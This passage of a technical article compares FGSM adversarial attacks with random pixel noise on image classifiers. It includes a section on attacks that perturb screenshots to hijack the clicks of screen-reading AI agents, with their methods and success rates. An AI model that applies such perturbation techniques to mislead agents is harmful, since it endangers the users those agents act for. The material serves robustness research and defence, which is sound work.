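The same calculation works for the other three noises, because it only requires the changes to be independent and average zero, not to be normally distributed. The standard deviation of the shift is then $\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2 v_i}$, where $v_i$ is the variance of the noise at each value. If the large weights don't fall mainly on bright or mainly on dark areas, this is again about $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_2$, where ε is the RMS change averaged over the picture. By the central limit theorem, the total shift is also roughly normal as long as many values contribute to it. Even salt-and-pepper noise at $p$ = 1.8% alters 2,800 values, which is enough.

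The brightness of the relevant areas makes some difference, especially for speckle. At the strengths from the previous section and before clipping, speckle noise would shift a score that depended only on white areas 1.7 times as much as Gaussian noise would, and a score that depended only on pixels at level 26 about a sixth as much. Programs that turn whole pixels black or white, instead of single colour values, can increase the effect of salt-and-pepper noise by a factor of up to √3, because the three changes in a pixel are then no longer independent. All these factors are small compared with 388, so on this calculation none of the random noises should come close to FGSM. Their ranking should depend on the picture and the classifier. These results are derived for a linear score, not measured on a network.

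Noise doesn't cancel out completely if it is biased. Clipping and salt-and-pepper noise both shift pixels towards mid-grey on average, and these average shifts are the same in every draw. If they happen to line up with the weights, they add up across the picture just as the changes from FGSM do.

This can matter a lot in the line pictures, whose background is nearly black. With clipping, Gaussian noise with σ = 20 levels lightens a black area by about 8 levels on average, over three times the 2.5 levels that separate the darker class from the boundary. The noise would therefore make the classifier mislabel practically every picture of the darker class and none of the brighter class. A classifier that relies on total brightness is an extreme case. In an ordinary photograph, this bias slightly reduces contrast, which is probably harmless to a network trained on photographs with varied exposure.

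### From a linear score to a neural network

A neural network's decision boundary can curve because the network isn't a single weighted sum. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) worked out how much the linear result depends on a flat boundary. They measure perturbations with the $L_2$ norm and use $d$ for the number of values, called $n$ above.

Let $r$ be the distance from a picture to the nearest point on the boundary. An attacker who may move in any direction needs a change of length $r$. Now restrict the attacker to a randomly chosen subspace of $m$ dimensions, which means to combinations of $m$ random patterns. The attacker may still look for the best combination. The part of the ideal direction that lies within the subspace typically has a relative length of √(m/d), so the attacker must go further by the inverse of that factor:

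$$\text{distance needed} \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\; r$$

Setting $m = d$ gives the full attack. With $m = 1$, the attacker can only adjust the strength of one random pattern, which corresponds to random noise and gives the factor √d. Between these extremes, the distance falls quickly as $m$ grows. An attacker who can search 1% of the dimensions needs only 10 times the smallest possible change.

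For networks, the result holds if the boundary between the original label and its close competitors bends gently enough. Fawzi and colleagues measure bending by the largest ball that fits against the boundary. The ball's radius must be at least $5d/m$ times the distance $r$, so the condition gets stricter as $m$ gets smaller. This means at least 500 times $r$ when $m = d/100$, and more than 750,000 times $r$ for random noise ($m = 1$) on a 224 by 224 colour picture.

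They tested the formula on four trained networks, averaging over 1,000 pictures for each. The table gives the distance they measured divided by the distance the formula predicts, so 1.00 means perfect agreement.

| Share of dimensions searched ($m/d$) | Predicted multiple of $r$ | LeNet, MNIST | LeNet, CIFAR-10 | VGG-F, ImageNet | VGG-19, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
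| 1/16 | 4 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 1/36 | 6 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| 1/64 | 8 | 1.01 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 1/100 | 10 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten categories. The agreement is very close, but the table stops at 1/100 of the dimensions. For an ImageNet picture, that still leaves about 1,500 patterns to combine, which is far from purely random noise. For purely random noise, the paper shows one example, a picture of a cauliflower that VGG-F labels "artichoke" after the change. The random noise is clearly visible, while a search among ten random patterns needs much less change, and the full attack needs even less. The theorem is also imprecise for purely random noise. For a linear classifier with two labels, it guarantees only with 70% probability that a random pattern needs between 0.3√d and 33√d times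 the smallest change.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues tested random noise on many more pictures in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023). For each picture, they first used a gradient-based attack to find a small perturbation that fooled the classifier. Where this succeeded, they tried 2,000 random perturbations of up to 10 times that length, drawn evenly from a ball. On ImageNet, at least one of the 2,000 fooled ResNet50 on only 2.5% of these pictures, and VGG19 on 1.4%. The gradient-based attack had succeeded on 94% and 97% of pictures, respectively.

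Noise of 10 times the length did better on smaller pictures. Sutton and colleagues trained separate classifiers for pairs of categories. For a typical pair from CIFAR-10, at least one of the 2,000 tries succeeded on about 41% of the pictures, compared with 0.2% when the noise was only 2 times the length instead of 10. The √n argument predicts this dependence on picture size, since √n is only about 55 for CIFAR-10.

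The exact numbers fit a flat boundary less well. If the boundary were flat and at the distance the attack found, noise 10 times as long should almost never succeed on CIFAR-10, even in 2,000 tries. The 41% would make sense if the nearest errors were at about 60% of that distance, and a simple attack could easily miss them by that much. For the few ImageNet pictures where noise succeeded, either the attack missed a much closer error or the boundary bends towards the noise.

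### From the error rate under noise to the nearest error

The relationship also works in reverse, so that the failures a classifier makes under Gaussian noise indicate how close the nearest error is. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give the formula for a flat boundary:

$$\text{distance} = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{error rate})$$

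Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which gives the probability that a normal value lies below a given number of standard deviations. $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. Only the noise in the direction that leads straight to the boundary matters, and this noise is a single normal value with standard deviation σ. The classifier makes an error when this value exceeds the distance to the boundary. If that happens in 1% of draws, the boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations away.

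Their example is a linear classifier with a 1% error rate under noise with σ = 0.1, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The nearest error is then 2.33 × 0.1, or about 0.23, away from the original. In three dimensions, a typical noisy point would lie about 0.17 from the original, closer than the nearest error. But a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so a typical noisy copy lies √3,072 × 0.1 = 5.54 away, 24 times as far as the nearest error. In RMS terms, the noise changes the picture by 25.5 levels, while the smallest change that causes an error is about 1.1 levels.

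Even a 1% error rate in such strong noise implies that an almost invisible perturbation can fool the classifier. Reducing the error rate helps surprisingly little. At one error in a million draws, the nearest error would still be only 4.75σ from the original image, while a typical noisy copy is 55σ away.

Ford and colleagues tested this on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including some trained on noisy or adversarial pictures. For each test picture, they compared the noise strength that caused a 1% error rate with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. Most points lay close to the line that the formula predicts. The network with adversarial training deviated most, with its nearest errors further away than predicted. Because PGD may miss the nearest error, the measured distances are upper limits on the true distances.

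One of their ImageNet examples illustrates the scatter. Noise with σ = 0.08 made the network label the image a miniature poodle in 0.1% of draws. If the boundary were flat, the nearest "poodle" error would be at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. When they allowed any wrong label, they found an error at 0.024, ten times closer than the flat-boundary estimate for "poodle". A flat boundary describes the border with one particular label reasonably well, but noise may rarely produce the label that is easiest for an attacker to reach.

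Even the distance of 0.189 corresponds to an RMS change of only about 0.12 levels, and rounding to whole levels would probably erase most of it. FGSM has to move every value by at least one level for the result to survive in an ordinary file, so it can change the image far more than necessary.

### A partly correct gradient is enough

If the signs matter because small effects add up, an attacker shouldn't need to get all of them right. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly tested this in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) by giving FGSM the correct signs for only some of the values. They used one network each for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 1,000 random pictures from each collection. The networks mislabeled about 70% of the pictures when FGSM had the correct signs for just the 30% of values with the largest gradient entries.

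The linear calculation makes this plausible. If the entries of $g$ follow a bell curve, the largest 30% by magnitude account for about 58% of $\lVert g\rVert_1$. With random signs, the rest would add almost nothing on average, so the attack would keep a little over half of its effect. For a picture with 150,528 values, that is about 180 times the typical effect of Gaussian noise.

This also helps an attacker who can't compute the gradient. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's attack starts with a random guess, flips the signs of large blocks of values, and keeps each flip that raises the loss. The attacker needs the loss for each altered picture, but not the weights. On a standard MNIST network, the attack succeeded after 12 queries on average.

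### The dispute over linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues presented FGSM as evidence that neural networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Designers choose nearly linear building blocks because these are easier to train, and small changes then add up in a network much as they do in a weighted sum. In one of their examples, the raw scores for a digit changed almost linearly with ε.

Goodfellow and colleagues also compared different types of classifier. A radial basis function network is strongly non-linear, and its confidence falls with distance from a central pattern. FGSM made it mislabel 55.4% of MNIST digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. When the maxout network and the linear softmax classifier both mislabelled a picture made to fool the maxout network, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The researchers took this as a sign that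 networks learn something close to a linear classifier.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the assumption that a network is linear around a picture. Many networks consist of a huge number of pieces, and the output is exactly linear within each one. They developed a way to find every point where a straight line between two pictures passes from one piece to the next. The line from a picture to its FGSM version crossed many pieces, so the networks were not strictly linear around the picture. In normally trained networks on one of their two collections, this line crossed a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of length as a line in a random direction.

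The linear account could still hold if the many pieces crossed all had nearly the same slope, and Sotoudeh and Thakur tested that too. The gradient at the original picture differed from the gradients along the way by more than 250% on average. They also found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer pieces along a given line. If too much linearity were the problem, one would expect those networks to have more pieces.

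These results are strong evidence against the claim that networks are nearly linear over the length of an FGSM step. The success of repeated-step attacks is further evidence, because if the gradient were constant, recomputing it would not improve on a single step. But FGSM can work without a constant gradient. An error of 250% includes differences in both size and direction, whereas FGSM uses only the gradient's signs, and many of them can be wrong before the attack fails.

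In 2015, Fawzi and colleagues proposed instead that classifiers are vulnerable because they are not flexible enough for their task. In a four-pixel version of the line example, a classifier that also multiplies pairs of pixel values can recognise the line's direction, and the smallest change that fools it visibly alters the line. On this view, the classifier that sums brightness is vulnerable because it relies on a weak clue that happens to separate the classes. The proofs cover linear and quadratic classifiers, so they support this explanation for deep networks only by analogy.

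The comparison with noise doesn't depend on which explanation of the cause is right, because the √d result needs a decision boundary that is nearly flat close to the picture, which is a weaker condition than a linear network. The cube of a weighted sum, for example, is far from linear, but it changes sign at the same flat boundary as the sum. Fawzi and colleagues (2016) and Ford and colleagues both found boundaries that were mostly close to straight in two-dimensional slices through the space of images, though such slices show only a tiny part of a space with thousands of dimensions.

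The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about the geometry of the normal distribution, gives a bound that holds for a boundary of any shape. If the error rate is below 50%, at least half of all noisy copies of a picture lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{error rate})$ of an error. No boundary with the same error rate keeps the typical noisy copy farther from an error than a flat one does. The theorem applies to the noisy copies, not to the clean original. For example, if a classifier mislabels 1% of noisy CIFAR-10 pictures at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies are within a distance of 0.23 of an error.

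## What happened when all five were tried on browser icons?

Yu and colleagues tried all five perturbations on a trained network. They wanted to alter the icons of four web browsers so that malicious software could not find them on a screen but users still could. If the linear calculation held for this network, FGSM would be far more effective than the random noises, which would differ much less from one another. The results only partly match that, probably in part because of how Yu and colleagues made the noise.

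The network was an object detector built with Google's TensorFlow software. Yu and colleagues trained it on about 200 images per icon, half with the large desktop version and half with the small taskbar version. They made each image by pasting the icon onto a screen picture and cutting out the surrounding 300 by 300 pixels. The training images therefore had many backgrounds, but the icon itself hardly varied, so even mild noise made it look different from the icons in training.

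The researchers prepared the icons for FGSM in two ways. With resizing, they enlarged the icon, applied FGSM and shrank the result to the icon's original size. With padding, they surrounded the icon with background colour, applied FGSM and cut the icon out again. The table gives the detector's confidence in the correct icon, unless an entry lists a different icon. A dash means they reported no result.

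| Change to the icon | Chrome | Edge | Firefox | Opera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97–99% | 97–99% | 97–99% | 97–99% |
| FGSM with resizing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 75–80%; rarely "Edge", about 77% |
| FGSM with padding | 77% | 67% | 75–80% | 65% |
| Gaussian, σ = 3 | – | – | – | 75% |
| Gaussian, σ = 4 | – | – | – | 0% |
| Gaussian, σ = 5 | – | – | – | "Firefox", 76% |
| Gaussian, σ = 15 | – | 82% | 86% | – |
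| Gaussian, σ = 20 | 81–85% | 0% | 75% | – |
| Gaussian, σ = 25 | 0% | – | – | – |
| Salt-and-pepper | 88–90% | 95–97% | 80% | 99% |
| Poisson, "λ = 100" | 88% | 96% | 92% | "Chrome", 74% |
| Poisson, "λ = 500" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Speckle | 0% | 70% | 0% | 0% |

A 0% in the table probably means that the score fell below a cut-off and the detector reported nothing. The lowest other figure is 65%, and a score that fell gradually should sometimes land on 20% or 40%. Yu and colleagues don't mention a cut-off, so this is an inference. If it is right, Opera's apparent drop from 75% at σ = 3 to 0% at σ = 4 could have been a fall of little more than 10 points.

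### The ranking depends on how the icons looked

Yu and colleagues rank FGSM first and Gaussian noise as the best of the random methods because, in their judgement, the icons still looked right with either one. The detector's results alone don't support that order. Poisson noise at λ = 500 hid all four icons, while FGSM with resizing, Gaussian noise and speckle noise each hid three, and FGSM with padding hid none.

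They describe the FGSM icons as very similar to the originals. Chrome with Gaussian noise at σ = 20 was still easy to recognise, though icons became harder to make out as σ rose. Chrome with Poisson noise at λ = 500 was recognisable but very noisy. Salt-and-pepper noise had no useful middle range, because either people and the detector both recognised the icon or neither did. Firefox needed more of this noise than the other icons before its score dropped to 80%, and by then the icon looked much less like Firefox. Speckle noise overwhelmed Chrome and Firefox almost completely.

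Opera doesn't fit the ranking. It was still detected at 75–80% after FGSM with resizing, but Gaussian noise with σ = 4, a faint grain with a PSNR of about 36 dB, hid it. Speckle noise also hid Opera from the detector while leaving it recognisable to people, which was the aim of the experiment. Yu and colleagues rejected speckle noise because they wanted every icon to remain recognisable to people, but they didn't require FGSM to hide every icon from the detector.

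The judgement about appearance is also the least supported part of the experiment. Yu and colleagues report no participants or ratings, so they apparently judged the icons by eye, already knowing which icon they were looking at. A user scanning a crowded taskbar doesn't have that knowledge. *MIRAGE* (2026), a later study of altered web pages, showed 30 people pairs of screenshots and asked which one in each pair looked malicious. This tested suspicion rather than recognition, but it at least didn't rely on the researchers' own judgement.

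### Unmatched strengths

Yu and colleagues give no ε for FGSM, no density for salt-and-pepper noise and no strength for speckle noise, so the RMS changes can't be compared. A ranking by appearance would still be informative if all five perturbations had changed the icons by the same amount.

Gaussian noise had an advantage here because the researchers adjusted σ separately for each icon, from 3 for Opera to 25 for Chrome. This made it easier to find a strength at which the detector fails but a person can still recognize the icon. They report only two settings for Poisson noise, far apart, and one result per icon for speckle noise. Milder speckle noise might have fooled the detector on Chrome while leaving the icon recognizable to a person.

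Yu and colleagues could have followed better practice from a paper they cite for their salt-and-pepper formula, *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (2019). In it, Li, Ji and colleagues measured their altered pictures by PSNR, by the number of changed pixels and by SSIM, an index of structural similarity. They put the usual PSNR of visually acceptable pictures at 20 to 40 dB. Gaussian noise with σ = 25, the amount that hid Chrome, comes to about 20.2 dB before clipping, so it only just qualifies. Where FGSM would fall on this scale is unknown.

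Even a published ε would not settle it, because resizing changes the perturbation. Shrinking a picture averages neighbouring pixels, so the changes partly cancel where FGSM raised one pixel and lowered the next. If an icon 48 pixels wide were enlarged to 300 pixels for the attack, and the signs of neighbouring changes were unrelated, shrinking it back would cut the RMS change to roughly a sixth of ε. The resized version was the one that worked, even though shrinking would be expected to weaken the attack. Resizing can also blur an icon, and Yu and colleagues report no result for resizing alone, so the blur may have caused some of the effect credited to FGSM.

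When an icon is padded, FGSM alters the whole padded picture, and cropping back to the icon then discards every change to the background. For example, cropping a 48-pixel icon out of a 300-pixel square would keep only 2.6% of the altered values. The actual sizes may have been different, but a loss like this would help explain why padding did so little.

Small pictures also reduce the advantage that FGSM can have over noise, from a factor of 388 to at most about 83 for a 48-by-48-pixel icon and about 42 for a 24-by-24 one. Those factors are still large, yet FGSM failed to hide the Opera icon when noise with a σ of 4 succeeded. The attack probably lost most of its effect, either in the resizing or because ε was very small.

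The experiment was also small, with four icons and one detector, and Yu and colleagues don't say how many random draws they used for each noise result. With a new draw, the detector might have found Opera at σ = 4 and missed it at σ = 3. The detector also made mistakes on unaltered screenshots. In one of the four tested, it labelled the Chrome icon in the taskbar "Opera" with 75% confidence, much like its confusion of Opera with Chrome under Poisson noise. Yu and colleagues suspected that the simple shapes of the Edge and Opera icons, a blue "e" and a red "O", made such errors more likely.

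### What was the Poisson noise?

With Poisson noise, the detector did worse at λ = 500 than at λ = 100, although a higher λ should mean weaker noise. At λ = 100 it still recognised three of the four icons with at least 88% confidence, but at λ = 500 it found none. For a picture with evenly spread brightness, the RMS change is about 18 levels at λ = 100 and about 8 at λ = 500.

Yu and colleagues also mention that, oddly, the colours were often inverted at λ = 100. Photon noise doesn't invert colours, but a programming error could. Suppose they drew random numbers from a Poisson distribution with mean λ and added them to the pixel values, as one does with Gaussian noise. The sums would often exceed 255, and the result would then depend on the software. OpenCV's *Arithmetic Operations on Images*, a tutorial for a widely used image library, gives the example of 250 + 10. The library's own function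 returns 255, but ordinary addition of 8-bit numbers in NumPy, Python's standard package for numerical work, starts again from zero after 255 and returns 4.

With λ = 100, the added numbers average 100 and have a standard deviation of 10. A dark value of 50 becomes about 150, while a bright value of 200 becomes about 300, which wraps round to 44. On average, values above 155 end up darker than those that started at 155 or below, which would look a lot like inverted colours.

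With λ = 500, the noise has an average of 500 and a standard deviation of about 22. Since 500 is 12 less than twice 256, the wrapped result is on average 12 levels below the original. A value of 200 becomes about 188, give or take 22. Most colours would remain recognisable despite heavy grain, although values close to 0 or 255 would often jump to the opposite end of the range. This fits the description of the Chrome icon as noisy but recognisable. If the software had clipped the sums instead of wrapping them, the icon would have been a plain white square.

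The detector's behaviour also fits. A grain of 22 levels lies between a σ of 20, at which the detector still found Chrome, and a σ of 25, at which it did not. A grain of 10 levels is below any σ that hid Chrome, Edge or Firefox, but well above the σ of 4 that hid Opera, the only icon the detector misread at λ = 100.

All this is an inference from the published results, and confirming it would require the code. If it is correct, the experiment tested something close to Gaussian noise with a shift in colour, not photon noise, because the random part was equally strong in dark and bright areas. The shift also shows how poorly the RMS change can predict errors. If brightness is evenly spread and pixel values wrap around, λ = 100 changes the picture by about 124 levels and λ = 500 by about 68, yet λ = 500 did far more harm, apparently because the detector coped better with wrong colours than with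 grain.

The same mistake could have affected the Gaussian noise. Adding 1 to a red value of 255 would turn it to 0, which might explain why so little noise hid the bright red Opera icon. But the mistake would also have filled the white ring in Chrome's icon with dark dots, and the detector still recognised Chrome at σ = 20, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The speckle noise may have been far too strong. The sample code in *how to add noise using skimage*, a copied programming answer, amounts to a speckle strength of $s$ = 1. That is more than seven times the strength that matches Gaussian noise with σ = 20, and it would obscure any icon. It is unknown whether Yu and colleagues used similar code.

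### Later tests on models that read screens

More recent studies attack models that take a screenshot and an instruction such as "open the settings" and return the point to click. In these tests, computed perturbations again do much more damage than random ones. The random noises can't be ranked from these studies, because those that compare both kinds of perturbation include only one random noise each.

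Zhao, Chen and Wang (2025), in *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks*, tested three such models on screenshots from phones, desktop computers and websites. They first tried four mild disturbances: Gaussian noise, blur, colour changes and contrast changes. Blur caused the largest drop in correct clicks, 5.27%. They then ran 100 steps of PGD with ε = 16 levels. The attack used only the part of the model that turns the picture into internal features, and it pushed those features as far as possible from their original values. The models lost between 41% and 73% of their correct clicks, depending on the model and the resolution.

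Icons were easier to attack than text. Zhao and colleagues tested two models at high resolution, and the table shows the share of correct clicks each one lost.

| Type of screen | OS-Atlas, text | OS-Atlas, icons | UGround, text | UGround, icons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 36% | 60% | 23% | 44% |
| Desktop | 63% | 74% | 46% | 66% |
| Web | 53% | 68% | 29% | 40% |

The main text doesn't give σ for the Gaussian noise. If the noise was weaker than 16 levels, the gap between 5% and 41–73% exaggerates the benefit of computing the perturbation. In *MissClick*, Ran and Zhao (2026) made a more even comparison by drawing random noise uniformly from −ε to +ε, the same range that limited their attack. Their attack repeats the FGSM step to push the click as far as possible from the right place. It succeeded on 75.07% of tasks with OS-Atlas and 72.93% with UGround. Random noise was one of three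 simpler methods, the best of which was 16.62 and 30.72 points behind, so the noise succeeded on at most about 58% and 42% of tasks. Its actual rates may have been lower, since the other two methods also used gradients.

Even an equal ε slightly favours FGSM, because uniform noise between −16 and +16 levels has an RMS change of only about 9. The noise range would have to be 1.7 times as wide to match FGSM's RMS change of 16.

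These results support the first half of the ranking by Yu and colleagues, but only for methods that recompute the gradient many times. They provide little evidence about a single FGSM step, which the icon experiment used. They do show how much the attack's strength, ε, matters. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026), the average success of a computed attack on five models rose from 73.2% at ε = 8 levels to 93.8% at 16 and 98.9% at 32. An FGSM result is therefore hard to interpret without its ε.

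The closest comparison for the random noises predates the icon experiment. *VisualPhishNet* (2019) describes a system that recognises fake websites by matching their screenshots to the real ones. Gaussian noise with σ = 25.5 levels lowered its matching accuracy by 1.9%, and salt-and-pepper noise at 5% lowered it by 2.07%. At σ of about 81 levels and a density of 15%, the losses were 6.71% and 6.54%. On a white page background, the weaker settings correspond to an RMS change of about 18 levels for the clipped Gaussian noise and 40 for salt-and-pepper. Gaussian noise therefore did similar damage with a smaller change, which agrees with the icon experiment. The size of the effect was very different, however. Nearly the same σ that stopped the icon detector from finding Chrome lowered this system's accuracy by less than 2%. The icon detector was trained on near-identical copies of four icons,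 so its results are a poor guide to how much noise other systems can tolerate.

Newer benchmarks for screen-reading models mostly use "noise" to mean disruptions on the screen rather than random changes to pixels. *RealGUINoise* (2026) covers cookie banners, autoplaying videos and other clutter, and *AgentHijack* (2026) covers pop-ups, overlaid marks and changes of resolution. These problems are more realistic for software that clicks through websites, but the benchmarks don't show how Poisson or speckle noise affects a model.

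Random pixel noise has also been used as a defense. *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (2025) reports that a computed attack succeeded about 60% of the time against one screen-reading model on the site RedNote. Adding random noise of up to 8 levels to the uploaded images cut the rate to 11.84% but visibly reduced image quality.

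## Which of the five causes the most errors in larger tests?

Larger tests support the claim that a computed perturbation causes more errors than random noise of similar strength, although few of them compare FGSM with noise directly. The ranking of the four noises varies between tests, partly because ImageNet-C, the usual benchmark for random noise, doesn't apply its noises at equal strength.

### ImageNet-C and the early networks

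Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by corrupting ImageNet's validation photographs in 15 ways, such as blur and fog, each at five severities. Three of the 15 are noises: Gaussian noise, shot noise (Poisson) and impulse noise, a coloured form of salt-and-pepper. Speckle noise is in a small extra set that developers may use to tune their networks. Developers should not train networks on the main 15, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well networks handle corruptions they haven't seen.

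The benchmark averages a network's error rate over the five severities of a corruption, then divides the result by the average for AlexNet, a network from 2012. Multiplying each score by AlexNet's average gives the following error rates.

| Network | No noise | Gaussian | Shot | Impulse | Speckle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 88.6% | 89.4% | 92.3% | 84.5% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 79% | 81% | 88% | – |
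| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 71% | 73% | 77% | – |

Impulse noise caused the most errors in all seven networks that Hendrycks and Dietterich list, all of which are now old. Error rates under Gaussian and shot noise differed by at most about 3 percentage points. Gaussian noise added about 45 points to AlexNet's error rate and about 47 to ResNet-50's, so ResNet-50 made fewer mistakes on noisy pictures only because it made fewer on clean ones.

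ImageNet-P, the companion benchmark to ImageNet-C, uses much fainter noise and measures how often a classifier's label for a noisy picture differs from its label for the clean one. AlexNet changed its label on 30.1% of pictures with shot (Poisson) noise, 23.7% with Gaussian noise and 18.7% with speckle. The three types rank in the same order in ImageNet-C.

### The severities are not matched

The benchmark's Gaussian and shot settings appear in YAMLE, a software library with a copy of the ImageNet-C code, and *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025) lists the impulse settings. The earlier conversion, σ² = 1/(2λ) = *p*/3, gives the RMS change for each setting in a picture with evenly spread brightness. At severity 1, impulse noise makes the largest change, about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.09 for shot noise and 0.08 for Gaussian. At severity 5, it makes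 the smallest change, 0.30, compared with 0.41 for shot noise and 0.38 for Gaussian.

That calculation leaves out clipping, which has a large effect at these strengths. The next table gives the RMS change in levels, with the value after clipping in brackets for Gaussian and shot noise.

| Severity | Gaussian σ | RMS change | Shot λ | RMS change | Impulse *p* | RMS change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
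| 1 | 0.08 | 20 (20) | 60 | 23 (22) | 3% | 26 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 31 (29) | 25 | 36 (33) | 6% | 36 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 46 (41) | 12 | 52 (45) | 9% | 44 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 66 (56) | 5 | 81 (66) | 17% | 61 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 97 (75) | 3 | 104 (81) | 27% | 77 |

After clipping, the three noises are much closer in strength at severity 5 than their settings suggest, but Gaussian noise is the weakest at every severity. That alone could explain why it caused slightly fewer errors than shot noise in the early networks, so those results don't show that Gaussian noise is milder at equal strength.

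Impulse noise is harder to rank. It is stronger than shot noise at severities 1 and 2 and slightly weaker from 3 to 5. AlexNet's average error is around 90%, so it must fail on nearly every image at the highest severities. Most of the difference between noises therefore probably arises at the mildest severities, where impulse noise is stronger. AlexNet's gap of 3 points could well disappear if the strengths were equal, but VGG-19's gap of about 6 points is more likely to remain.

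The files are also lightly compressed JPEGs, as Hendrycks and Dietterich point out. Compression slightly changes fine grain, so the true RMS changes will differ somewhat from those in the table.

The same severity number stands for different strengths in different versions of the benchmark. For pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, the code in YAMLE uses a σ of 0.04 to 0.10 and a λ of 500 to 50. The strongest Gaussian noise for these small pictures is weaker than severity 2 for large ones. Two papers can therefore both report results at "severity 5" even though one used almost four times as much noise as the other.

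Severity levels are even less comparable across different kinds of corruption. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tested nine vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question and answer in words. High-severity darkening lowered their accuracy by an average of 1.6 percentage points, while low-severity glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, lowered it by 8.1.

### Newer models

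Few papers report error rates by noise type and severity for models from 2025 and 2026. Recent papers often average results across noise types or test only one. The most detailed recent figures are for CLIP, a 2021 model that matches pictures with written descriptions and that many later systems build on.

*Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP mislabelled 87.0% of ImageNet-C pictures under Gaussian noise, 86.3% under impulse noise and 85.6% under shot noise. Gaussian noise caused slightly more errors than impulse noise, which no longer ranks first. The order was the same with two methods that adapt CLIP while it is in use.

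Accuracies this low suggest that the pictures were at severity 5. If so, the RMS changes after clipping were about 75 levels for Gaussian noise, 77 for impulse noise and 81 for shot noise, and Gaussian noise caused the most errors despite changing the pictures least. This is one of the few comparisons in which the noises are nearly equal in strength, and their accuracies differ by at most 1.4 points.

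Similarly, *SwordBench* (2026) found that Gaussian noise visibly lowered CLIP's accuracy from severity 3, but shot noise only from severity 4. At severity 3, shot noise is slightly stronger than Gaussian noise by RMS change, so CLIP seems to tolerate shot noise better. This may be because shot noise leaves the dark parts of a picture nearly intact, but nobody has tested that explanation on CLIP. *SwordBench* left severity 5 out of its main experiments because that level alters the pictures too drastically.

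Error rates are harder to interpret for models that answer in words. A model may guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question from its wording alone, so its accuracy can stay fairly high even if it can make out nothing in the picture. *VLM-RobustBench* therefore also tests each model without a picture. It reports the damage from a corruption as a percentage of the accuracy the model gained from seeing the picture, so 100% means the corruption removed the whole gain.

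*Response Wide Shut?* (2025) found vision-language models fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because their huge training sets contain many imperfect pictures. Gaussian, shot and impulse noise were among the exceptions, which the paper studied more closely because they affect the models more. Its main comparison averages them with blur and snow, so it doesn't show how the three types of noise rank.

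*What do your logits know?* (2026) tested several models on yes-or-no questions about computer-drawn scenes of simple objects. Gaussian noise did more damage overall than glass blur or motion blur, and it harmed Qwen3-VL-8B most and Llama-3.2-11B least. As the noise grew, the models switched from "Yes" to "No", and their accuracy fell towards zero instead of the roughly 50% expected from random guessing. The correct answer must therefore nearly always have been "Yes", and the models apparently stopped finding the objects they were asked about, much like the icon detector that reported nothing. The same noise might have appeared harmless on questions whose correct answer was "No".

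### Google's Cloud Vision service in 2017

Before ImageNet-C existed, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) tested a commercial service with random noise in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*. They had no access to the network, its training data or its list of labels. They added 5% impulse noise to a picture and raised the density in steps of 5 percentage points until the service returned completely different labels. This is stricter than requiring only the top label to change, because the service returns several labels for each picture.

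Fooling an image recognition service on 100 ImageNet pictures took an average noise density of 14.25%, and 35% was always enough. The service labeled a teapot "Biology" at 10% noise and an airplane "Bird" at 20%. Hiding a face from it took more noise, 23.8% on average over 40 portraits. At 35% noise, the service could not read any of the printed text in one picture.

These were strong perturbations. If brightness values are evenly spread, a density of 14.25%, which falls between severities 3 and 4 of ImageNet-C, produces an RMS change of about 56 levels, and a density of 35% produces about 87. At the lower density, about 37% of the pixels have at least one altered colour value. Hosseini and colleagues judged that people could still easily recognise the objects, but they do not describe testing this with viewers.

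They also tried Gaussian noise and reported similar results, without giving a σ. The experiment therefore shows that both noises could defeat the service, but not which causes more errors. It includes no FGSM result.

*Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019) says the service had become more robust to altered inputs over the preceding years, but found that rotating a picture could still change its labels. Both tests are too old to show how much noise the service tolerates today.

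### How large is FGSM's lead at equal strength?

An ideal comparison would run FGSM and all four noises on one classifier at several matched strengths. *Salient object detection dataset with adversarial attacks* (Olague, Olague and colleagues, 2024) provides the pictures for something close to that. Its 56,387 images are meant for testing programs that mark the most conspicuous object in a picture. Each test picture has six FGSM versions, with ε at 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, and one version each with Gaussian, salt-and-pepper and speckle noise.

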